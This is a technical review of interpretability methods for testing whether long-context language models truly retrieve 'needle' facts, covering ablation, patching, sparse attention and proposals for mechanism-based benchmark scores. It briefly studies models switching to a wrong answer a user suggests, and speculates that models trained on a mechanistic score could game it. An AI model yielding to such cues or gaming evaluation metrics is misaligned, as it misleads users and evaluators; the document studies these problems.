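Most ablation studies test one group of components. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a whole pathway. They scattered up to ten needles, records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86", through about 10,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays. They then asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B how many records there were, with each model's reasoning mode off and on.

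With reasoning off, the model has to give the total immediately. Shan and colleagues propose that it arrives at the total in three stages, and they tested each stage separately.

1. Form: the vectors at the needles come to hold information that the count depends on. To test this, they replaced the needles with ordinary text of equal length, then put the clean states back at those positions, one layer at a time.
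2. Retrieve: attention heads at the answer position collect this information from all the needles. They chose the heads that attended most strongly and most evenly to the needles, and zeroed them at the answer position.
3. Consolidate: the answer position turns the information into a number. They copied the state at this position from one prompt into another with a different number of records.

For the first stage, they measured

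restoration = (|E_corrupted − N| − |E_restored − N|) / N

where N is the true count and E is the average of the numbers 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the model gives each of them. If there are four records and the patch raises E from 1 to 3, restoration is (3 − 1) / 4 = 50%. The effect was 47% to 50% at the first layer, and similar when they copied corrupted states into the clean run. The scale makes this look smaller than it is. E can't fall below 1, so if the corrupted run gives 1, even a perfect repair averages only about 71% over the ten counts. Restoring matched stretches of ordinary text did almost nothing.

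For the second stage, zeroing 32 of Qwen's 1,152 heads changed its answers by an average of 54.5% of the true count, and zeroing six of Gemma's heads changed its answers by 24.7%. Zeroing random heads from the same layers changed the answers by 4.0% for Qwen and 6.0% for Gemma. Shan and colleagues had chosen the heads using separate examples, so selection doesn't explain the effect.

These two results partly conflict. The strongest heads are mostly in layers 22 to 29 in Qwen and 30 to 36 in Gemma, but restoring the needles' states had little effect after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma. If Gemma's heads in layer 30 collected the count from the needles, restoring the needles' states at layer 20 should still have helped. Some of the information may reach the answer position earlier, and zeroing the later heads may disturb the answer in some other way.

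For the third stage, patching the final layer made Qwen give the other prompt's count in 23 of 24 cases and Gemma in all 26. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the final state at the answer position determines the next token, so copying all of it should transfer the answer however the model produced it. The earliest layer at which patching transfers the answer is more informative.

Shan and colleagues then combined the stages in one experiment. They restored the needles' states at an early layer and removed a small count-related component either from a few retrieval heads or from the answer position. As a control, they removed an equally large component unrelated to the count. Compared with the control, removing the count-related component from the heads raised the error by 12.6% of the true count in Qwen and 9.8% in Gemma. Removing it from the answer position raised the error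 by 53.9% in Qwen and 52.0% in Gemma.

The joint test is the best part of the design because it checks whether information that starts at the needles passes through the proposed heads. Some of it does, but the much larger effect at the answer position suggests that a good deal arrives through other heads, or in a form that the small component doesn't capture. The test covered only seven heads in Qwen and two in Gemma.

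The study also gives an example of information that a model contains but doesn't seem to use. A linear formula could predict how many records had appeared so far from the vector at a needle's last token, explaining 91% of the variation in Qwen. Yet restoring only that token's state had almost no effect on the answer, and pushing the last needle's vectors in the direction of a higher or lower count didn't reliably change it.

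The main experiment provides little evidence about the first link of the intended pathway. The essays contain no rival records, so a model could count every sentence that looks out of place. The running count was just as readable when Shan and colleagues removed the opening instruction, so that the model read the records before being told what to count. Either the records stand out even without the question, or the vectors partly reflect position in the text, which increases with the count.

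### When the model lists what it finds

With reasoning on, the models list the records one by one before giving the total. Zeroing the heads that attend to the next record made the next listed item wrong 60 percentage points more often in Qwen and 80 points more often in Gemma. Zeroing random heads in the same layers raised the error rate by 10 and 6.7 points. The final count failed in every trial when the next-record heads were zeroed, but it also failed 37 to 57 points more often with random heads. Because the heads stayed disabled for the rest of the response, much of the damage to the final count wasn't specific to retrieval. Each model had only ten trials.

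In a more revealing test, Shan and colleagues used lists without numbers and copied the internal states from a later item into the item before it. If those states encode the model's position in the list, the model should skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with none for Qwen and two for Gemma when the item's own states were patched in. After skipping, the models nearly always continued correctly from the new position.

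The states therefore influence which needle the model retrieves next. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that these states carry the content of the record as well as the count. The model may have relied on information about the last city it listed, without keeping a count.

The last test, on the final answer, found that blanking the original records with the finished list in place left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Blanking the list reduced it to 1% and 15%. Once these models have written the list, they get the total almost entirely from it. Shan and colleagues say that this doesn't establish the complete chain on any single set of examples, because they tested the steps on different sets.

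### Where the model looks and what it copies

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used patching to separate where in the text the model retrieves information from and what information it retrieves there. In their task, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then gives an instruction to swap the items in R and S, followed by a question about what R contains.

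Oh and Demberg used path patching, which changes only what one chosen head passes to another, whereas ordinary patching changes what a head passes to every later part of the model. They patched the later head's query to test whether the earlier head influences where it attends, and that later head's values to test whether the earlier head influences what it copies.

They found a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads in Gemma-2-9B this way, then ablated all the other heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Accuracy was 89%, against 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads, which is about chance for guessing among three objects. The 38 heads are therefore nearly sufficient for the task, as long as the parts of the model outside the attention heads keep working.

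Patching also suggested that the model stores the change rather than rewriting the contents of the boxes when it reads about the swap. At the end, it seems to work out that R now has what S had and retrieve the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it. In a benchmark with updated facts, the passage that supplies the answer may therefore differ from the one that directs the model to it, and both belong to the intended pathway.

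To find the heads that choose the location, Oh and Demberg replaced only the attention weights of some heads with those from a second prompt. When the second prompt required the model to look at the rabbit's position, the logit of "rabbit" on the original prompt rose by 6.79. As a control, they used a second prompt with the same positions but different objects, such as an egg, and the logit of "egg" rose by only 0.26.

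Oh and Demberg take the contrast as evidence that these heads select a location. The large rise is good evidence for that, but the control adds little. Attention weights contain only positions, and the original text was still in place, so the model had no egg to copy and almost any head would have passed the control.

The same design would suit a needle test. Suppose the archive text also says that Tomas keeps the boiler key. The tester runs the model once with each question and copies the retrieval heads' attention weights from the boiler run into the archive run. If the answer changes from "Mara" to "Tomas", those heads control which sentence the model reads, and the question controls the heads. Changing the question alone would show that the model uses the question, and patching also shows which heads are responsible.

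### Finding a wrong route

The same tools can show that a model reached its answer by a route the tester didn't intend. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong option, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B". They collected flips, which are questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but got wrong with it by choosing the cued option.

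Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected heads at the answer position with those from the prompt without the cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answer flips caused by the cue. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The cues included a user's suggestion, an invented earlier answer, an irrelevant fact and a wrongly labelled example. In two models, they also tested heads chosen without using one of these four types, and these heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips which that type caused. This is strong evidence that quite different cues act through many of the same heads.

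The evidence for a particular path between the heads is much weaker. Gupta and colleagues distinguish reader heads, which attend to the letter of the cued option, from writer heads, which strongly affect the answer but mostly attend elsewhere. To test whether the readers act through the writers in Gemma-2-2b, they froze the writers, which kept them from responding to changes in the readers.

| Heads patched in Gemma-2-2b | Flips reversed, of 76 | With the writers frozen |
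|---|---|---|
| Three readers | 17 | 1 |
| Three random heads from the same layers | 10 | 3 |

The readers reversed 17 of the 76 flips (first row), and random heads from the same layers reversed 10. With so few flips, the difference could be chance. Freezing the writers removed most of the effect in both cases. Gupta and colleagues therefore conclude that the path to the writers isn't specific to the readers. Many heads in those layers probably pass information to the writers, so a fair control has to come from the same layers.

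### Reasons for caution

One objection to ablation is that other components may compensate for the disabled one. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit of "Mara", and when the tester disables it, later heads add 2.5 more. The logit falls by only 0.5, so the head looks unimportant.

Shan and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen. When they disabled up to 64 of the heads that find the next record, the model still got the next item right in at least nine of ten trials. Accuracy fell to four in ten only when they disabled 128. After they disabled small groups, some later heads attended more to the needle. Shan and colleagues liken this to the backup heads that Kevin Wang and others described in 2023 and to the self-repair that Thomas McGrath and others called the hydra effect that same year. They didn't test whether the extra attention kept the answers correct.

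Self-repair hides the effects of ablation, so it is a reason to distrust a small drop but not a large one. Testers can respond by disabling larger groups of heads, or by freezing later heads as Gupta and colleagues did. Gema and colleagues' LOCOS score avoids the problem by measuring what a head contributes in the unmodified run.

A large drop is also hard to interpret, because the intervention may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Michalak and Abreu point out that every change distorts all later computations and that the errors build up as the model continues. Mean ablation reduces the problem. Patching uses states from real runs, but the combination can still be unnatural, because one head's output may encode "Mara" while the rest of the model has processed a text containing "Jonas".

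The best safeguard is a control that disturbs the model by the same amount. Shan and colleagues matched the size of the disturbance when they removed components of a state, but not when they disabled random heads. Disabling a head with a large output could therefore do more damage than disabling a random one, even if that head had nothing to do with retrieval. Patching in both directions, as they did at the needles, also helps because an accidental disruption is unlikely to restore a correct answer.

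Results can also depend on the prompt's format. In Gemma-2-2b, patching seven heads reversed 80% of the multiple-choice flips caused by a user's suggestion. When the model answered in its own words, patching them reversed only 15.6% of flips, against 1.3% to 7.1% for random heads. Gupta and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B without assistant training, placing eight unrelated exchanges before each question. The model followed the cue on 46% of the questions when the exchanges were written as chat turns and on none when the same texts had no chat roles, although this comparison covered only 41 items. A list of retrieval heads found with "The secret passphrase is" may also not transfer to a contract or a novel, so the tester should check it on the format being tested.

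The hardest problem is that the right and wrong routes to an answer may share components. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2b's attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal level, they removed 75% of the wrong answers that a misleading cue had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct cue had added. The model uses the same attention for both kinds of cue.

Needle tests probably have the same problem. A model that relies on the question and a model that picks out an unusual name may copy "Mara" with the same heads, so disabling those heads would stop both from answering. Copying in the attention weights from the boiler question can distinguish the two models, because it should change the answer to "Tomas" only in the model that relies on the question.

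## Can these tests be run at full length and turned into a benchmark score?

Most of the experiments that disable or patch parts of a model used texts of 10,000 tokens or fewer, while some benchmarks now use texts of up to a million. To use these experiments in a benchmark, testers need to be able to run them at full length, turn the results into a score, and access the model's internal values.

### What does it cost to look inside?

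An attention pattern is a table of the weights that one head assigns, with a row for each token and a column for each token it might attend to. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the table has 10 billion entries. Nearly half are always zero because a token can't attend to later ones, but at two bytes per entry the full table still takes up 20 GB. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers with 8 heads each, so storing all 272 patterns would take about 5.4 TB. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as 3.84 TB, which doesn't match the paper's own figures for heads and layers, but either amount is far more than a graphics card can hold. A text of a million tokens would need 100 times as much memory.

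Models don't have to store these tables to answer a question. A widely used program called FlashAttention computes each pattern in small blocks, so the memory it needs grows only in proportion to the text's length. Many tests also need only a few rows of the pattern. In Gemma 3 4B, the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to 100,000 earlier tokens take about 54 MB for all 272 heads.

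The amount of compute activation patching needs depends on where the tester patches. A change at the last token doesn't affect anything before it, so the model can reuse its stored keys and values and recompute only that token. A change at the needle affects everything after it, so the model has to recompute all the later text. If the needle is in the middle of the text, patching 272 heads there one at a time means running the second half of the text through the model 272 times.

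Splitting the text into pieces can reduce the running time, but this is risky for retrieval. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a method that scores each input token using second derivatives. The method took 1,230 seconds to process 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds, with a modest loss of accuracy. In a needle test, the needle and the question could end up in different windows, and the method could not then measure how one affects the other.

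### Tracing a route with Stream

Some questions do require the whole pattern, such as whether the needle's content moved to another position before the model answered. Rosser and colleagues designed Stream to find the important links in every head without storing the full tables. It adapts HiP attention, a method for making models faster.

1. Divide the text into blocks of, say, 32 tokens, which is roughly a sentence. For each block, divide the text before it into k stretches of equal length.
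2. Cut each stretch in half and score each half by how strongly the current block's queries match the keys in a sample from that half.
3. Keep the k halves with the highest scores, and repeat the cutting and scoring until each remaining piece is a single block.
4. Run the model with each head restricted to the blocks that it kept. Rosser and colleagues leave the first three layers unrestricted, because pruning them does more damage.
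5. Search for the smallest k at which the model still produces two consecutive tokens of its original output.

The archive text has 20,000 tokens, or 625 blocks. If k is 25, the last block starts with 25 stretches of 25 blocks each. Narrowing these down to single blocks takes five rounds of 50 scores each, or about 250 comparisons instead of 625. For a fixed k, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the text's length T, so the total running time is proportional to T log T. Memory grows in proportion to T.

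k may have to increase with the length of the text. In one 1,000-token example, the model needed six of the 31 blocks to retrieve the needle. At 20,000 tokens, Stream discarded 96% of the links, which leaves about 25 of 625 blocks. If these cases are typical, time and memory grow faster than the formulas suggest.

Rosser and colleagues ran the needle tests on Gemma 3 1B, using RULER's texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and report that Stream discarded 90% to 96% of the links. They also applied it to reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a small DeepSeek model, where it discarded 97% to 99%. They say the method scales to 100,000 tokens on consumer hardware, but they ran the needle tests only up to 20,000.

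To trace the needle's route, Rosser and colleagues compared the links that Stream kept at k = 6, when retrieval succeeded, with those it kept at k = 3, when retrieval failed. The needle was near the middle of a 1,000-token text, around block 16. Its content seemed to reach the answer partly through blocks 18 and 19 and partly through the last few blocks. This fits the evidence that models sometimes store a passage's content at later positions. They make no causal claims, and a stronger test would be to cut those links and check whether the answer changes.

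If a model gives the same answer with only 4% of its links, those links are sufficient to produce it. The original model may still have relied on other links, because the restriction could have made it use a backup route. A model that learned the answer in training might also pass this test without any link to the needle.

The search can also miss the needle. HiP attention scores each half by its first block, so it may discard a half that has the needle in a later block, even if the head attends strongly to that needle. Raising k makes this less likely, so the smallest k that succeeds may depend partly on how well the search works, not only on how many links the model needs.

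Stream also covers only attention, leaving out the layers that process each position separately, and Rosser and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee about which routes survive the pruning. They also found a positional bias. Every block keeps links to the same number of earlier blocks, so later blocks lose a larger share of their links. In texts over 8,000 tokens, heavier pruning made the model miss needles near the end. A tester could mistake this effect of pruning for a weakness of the model.

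*Stream* removes links from a finished model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that limiting a finished model to a fixed number of links per token breaks its performance. Stream partly avoids this by searching for a large enough k, but it checks only two tokens. Draye and colleagues instead trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to use fewer links, and it ended up using 0.44% of them while staying close to its original accuracy at predicting text. A model like that is easier to trace, but they trained it on sequences of only 512 tokens. It is also a different model, so tracing it wouldn't show how the original found a needle.

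### Models that select what to read

Many recent open-weight models no longer use full attention in every layer. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists several alternatives. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K3 combine attention with layers that compress the earlier text, and Gemma 4 limits some layers to nearby tokens. GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M3 use sparse attention, in which a selector picks a limited set of earlier tokens or blocks for a head to attend to.

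With sparse attention, one internal test takes much less compute, because the tester only has to record which blocks the selector picked. If it didn't pick the needle's block, the head can't have read the needle there. *Lost in a Few Heads* (2026) uses a needle test to find heads whose selectors miss the needle's block. The test runs once per model and compares the selector's choices with the blocks that would have received the most attention. Three heads attended to the needle whenever its block was available, but their selectors missed it when the text contained similar passages. Giving these three heads full attention recovered more of the lost performance than giving it to all the other heads together.

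The usual retrieval-head score, which counts how often a head copies the needle, ranked these three heads below heads that already found the needle, because a head can't copy from a block it can't access. A benchmark that used this score for all architectures could therefore miss the heads that cause a sparse model's failures.

### Turning internal tests into a pass rate

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose scoring models on whether they use the right mechanism. In their symbolic-mechanistic approach, they write symbolic rules that any model solving the task properly should satisfy, then test those rules mechanistically by changing the input and patching the model.

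They tried this on a simple task much like retrieval, in which the model has to turn an English request into an SQL database query. The request might be "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", while the schema (the description of the database) calls the column "website" and the table "backup". The model has to take these names from the schema and write "SELECT website FROM backup".

Habibi and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 33 million parameters, one with the schema and one without it. The copy trained without the schema had to learn which names usually go with which requests. They then tested both copies with and without the schema and got these results, in per cent.

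| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1 | 93.5 |
| No | Yes | 10.4 | 83.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.0 | 40.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0 | 99.1 |

The mechanistic score uses 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema, such as "price" and "cost". Each prompt's logit difference is the logit of the correct word minus the logit of its replacement, and Δ is the difference between the two prompts' values. A pair passes if it meets three rules.

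1. The model reacts to the schema, meaning that Δ is larger than 0.4 in either direction.
2. Copying the clean state at the changed word into the corrupted run, at a single layer, restores at least 90% of Δ.
3. The layer that most often works best across all pairs is among those that restore at least 90% for this pair.

The model trained with the schema passed on 76 pairs and the other on 59. Habibi and colleagues point out that this 17-point gap is much larger than the gap of about 5 points in the share of correct names. But the gap in accuracy on whole queries was 22 points, so ordinary accuracy separated the models at least as well. Withholding the schema separated them more clearly, because the accuracy of the model trained with it fell from 94% to zero, while the other model scored 72% without ever seeing a schema.

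A pass rate of 59% is also far too high for a model that Habibi and colleagues built to ignore the schema. One reason may be that the first rule accepts a change in either direction, so a model can pass when the schema merely confuses it. This model evidently reacted to the schema, because its accuracy fell from 72% to 10% when the schema was present.

The second rule probably adds little. The two prompts differ in only one word, so restoring the state at that word before the first layer would turn the corrupted prompt back into the clean one and give full recovery whatever the mechanism. Restoring it just after the first layer should give nearly full recovery. For the model trained with the schema, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passing cases. Habibi and colleagues interpret this as a reusable circuit, but we'd expect restoring the state at early layers to work well even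 without one.

### What would a haystack benchmark have to change?

Habibi and colleagues name retrieval as a suitable task for their approach because it has a well-defined intended method. Their test of the schema corresponds to swapping "Mara" for "Jonas", so it covers only the link from the needle's content to the answer. A haystack benchmark would need another rule for the link from the question to the needle, and the boiler-key question would work for this. Both rules should require the correct change, such as from "Mara" to "Tomas" when the question changes, rather than any change.

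The score would also need controls with known mechanisms. A tester could train one small model to answer by reading the question and another to pick the only unusual name, then choose cutoffs that pass the first and fail the second. Habibi and colleagues also want such control tasks for setting their thresholds. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests building shared benchmarks from artificial tasks with known circuits, but says it is unclear whether explanations of a model's mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

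A single attention cutoff may not work for every model. In Liu's retrieval tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B did well until its average attention to the needle fell to about 0.35, then got worse quickly. Other models started to get worse quickly at different attention levels. A benchmark that used 0.35 for all models would fail some that still retrieved reliably and pass others that didn't.

Somebody also has to define the intended mechanism before seeing any results. Otherwise, a researcher could look for the heads that respond to the needle and then declare them the right ones. The benchmark's designers are best placed to do this because they know what the score is supposed to mean. They should specify what information the answer must depend on, such as the question and the needle, because a rule about particular heads or layers won't carry over to a model with a different design.

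Rules like these also make it easier to judge a model fairly when it reaches the answer by an unexpected route. A model might copy the needle's content to a later position, or write out the relevant sentence and answer from that, as the models in Shan and colleagues' study did when they listed records. In both cases the model uses the question and the needle, but it could fail a rule that requires attention to the needle while it writes the answer. Habibi and colleagues' third rule can also fail sound methods, because it penalises a model that uses different layers for different questions, even if each way is sound.

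The score could have a third category, "unclassified", for correct answers that don't fit the expected route. The tester would count an item as failed only on positive evidence that the model used a substitute for retrieval, such as an answer that stays the same when the question changes. A high share of unclassified items would show that the rules don't describe the model well. Designers would still have to decide in advance whether working out the answer from a second passage counts as retrieval.

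The tests can be run on a random sample of RULER's 39,000 examples. Sampling 100 per length gives a pass rate with a margin of error of up to 10 points. Running each example twice, once with the original text and once with a name swapped, takes 200 passes per length. Changing the question at the end takes little extra compute because the model can reuse what it computed for the text.

An internal test can also score the benchmark instead of the model. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) disables parameters associated with an ability and measures the resulting drop in accuracy on a given benchmark, called the Ability Impact Score. Applied to retrieval, the method would help show whether a benchmark depends on it. Like disabling retrieval heads, the method wouldn't show whether the question guided the search.

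### What can outsiders test?

Anyone who can send prompts to a closed model can change the text, change the question and check citations. Attention scores, probes, ablation and patching need the model's weights or special access from its developer. Some attribution methods fall in between. ContextCite needs the probability the model gives to a fixed answer, and if the provider doesn't reveal that probability, the tester has to estimate it by running the model many times.

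Laboratories can run internal tests on their own models, but those that publish long-context results mostly report accuracy. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives needle accuracy at every depth in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and calls the success rate a "robust indicator" of retrieval ability.

The closest that laboratories have come to an internal test seems to be in work to reduce the computation attention needs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, maps which blocks of text the model's selector picks for each head. The selector picks nearby blocks and the start of the text for all heads, and different distant blocks for different groups of heads. According to LMSYS (2025), MiniMax had also analysed attention patterns while trying to make an earlier model, M2, more efficient, before it returned to full attention. Such analyses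 show which parts of the text heads generally attend to. To show that a particular answer came from the text, a laboratory would have to report whether the selector picked the needle's block for that question and whether the answer depended on that block.

Outside evaluators with access to the weights could run a fixed set of tests and publish only the pass rates, so the laboratory wouldn't have to reveal how its model works.

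Providers could also give users stronger evidence than a citation. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes a protocol in which a model declares what it needs to read and the system restricts its attention to that. The model can read the whole text, one region of it, or only its own recent output. The protocol works with existing models on texts of about 100,000 tokens.

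If the model declares the region around sentence 412 and then writes "Mara", we know it wasn't attending to the rest of the text when it wrote the name. But it may have chosen the answer during the survey, or the vectors in that region may contain information from earlier text, so changing the name in sentence 412 would still be a useful check.

### Does the measure survive training?

If laboratories start to compete on a mechanistic score, they will probably train their models to raise it, which would make the score a less reliable measure. This problem is known as Goodhart's law. RetMask comes close to this situation because it uses retrieval heads in training.

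In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) had a model answer ordinary prompts twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads disabled, then trained it to prefer the normal answers. The prompts averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495, but the training improved Llama-3.1-8B's results on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks. The table gives scores at 128,000 tokens, with two controls in which they disabled the same number of other heads instead.

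| Heads disabled to produce the worse answers | Average | Recall | Citations | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 95.13 | 3.09 | 13.73 |
| Random heads | 47.04 | 96.38 | 3.88 | 10.79 |
| Only heads that aren't retrieval heads | 47.19 | 96.69 | 3.45 | 11.38 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 95.44 | 5.25 | 18.16 |

The controls account for about a third of the gain in the average score, so most of the gain seems to depend on choosing retrieval heads. But for Qwen3-8B at the same length, disabling random heads gave a slightly higher score (45.86) than disabling retrieval heads (45.62).

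Training also raised the retrieval-head scores. In Llama, the 40 heads that Ma and Okazaki had disabled gained 0.051 on average, while the rest gained 0.001. Performance on the recall tasks, which most resemble a needle test, improved by only 0.31 points, less than with either control. Recall was already above 95%, which left little room for improvement, but the result still shows that retrieval-head scores can rise with almost no change in retrieval.

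RetMask trains a model to prefer one answer over another, and the higher scores are a side effect, so it doesn't show what would happen if a laboratory trained on the score directly. Direct training could make the score much less reliable. A model could raise its score by learning to attend to the name in the needle while writing "Mara", even if something else had already determined the answer.

To check for this, a tester could disable the same heads before and after training. If the score had risen but disabling the heads hurt performance less than before, the score would no longer be a good measure of what the model relies on. The tester should also search for retrieval heads again, because training may have shifted retrieval to other heads.

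Swap tests should stay more reliable if models are trained on them. A model that learns to answer "Jonas" whenever the needle contains "Jonas", and "Tomas" whenever the question is about the boiler key, has learned to use the needle and the question, though perhaps only in the benchmark's stock sentences. Testers would therefore need to keep some formats out of training, such as contracts or novels with differently worded needles.
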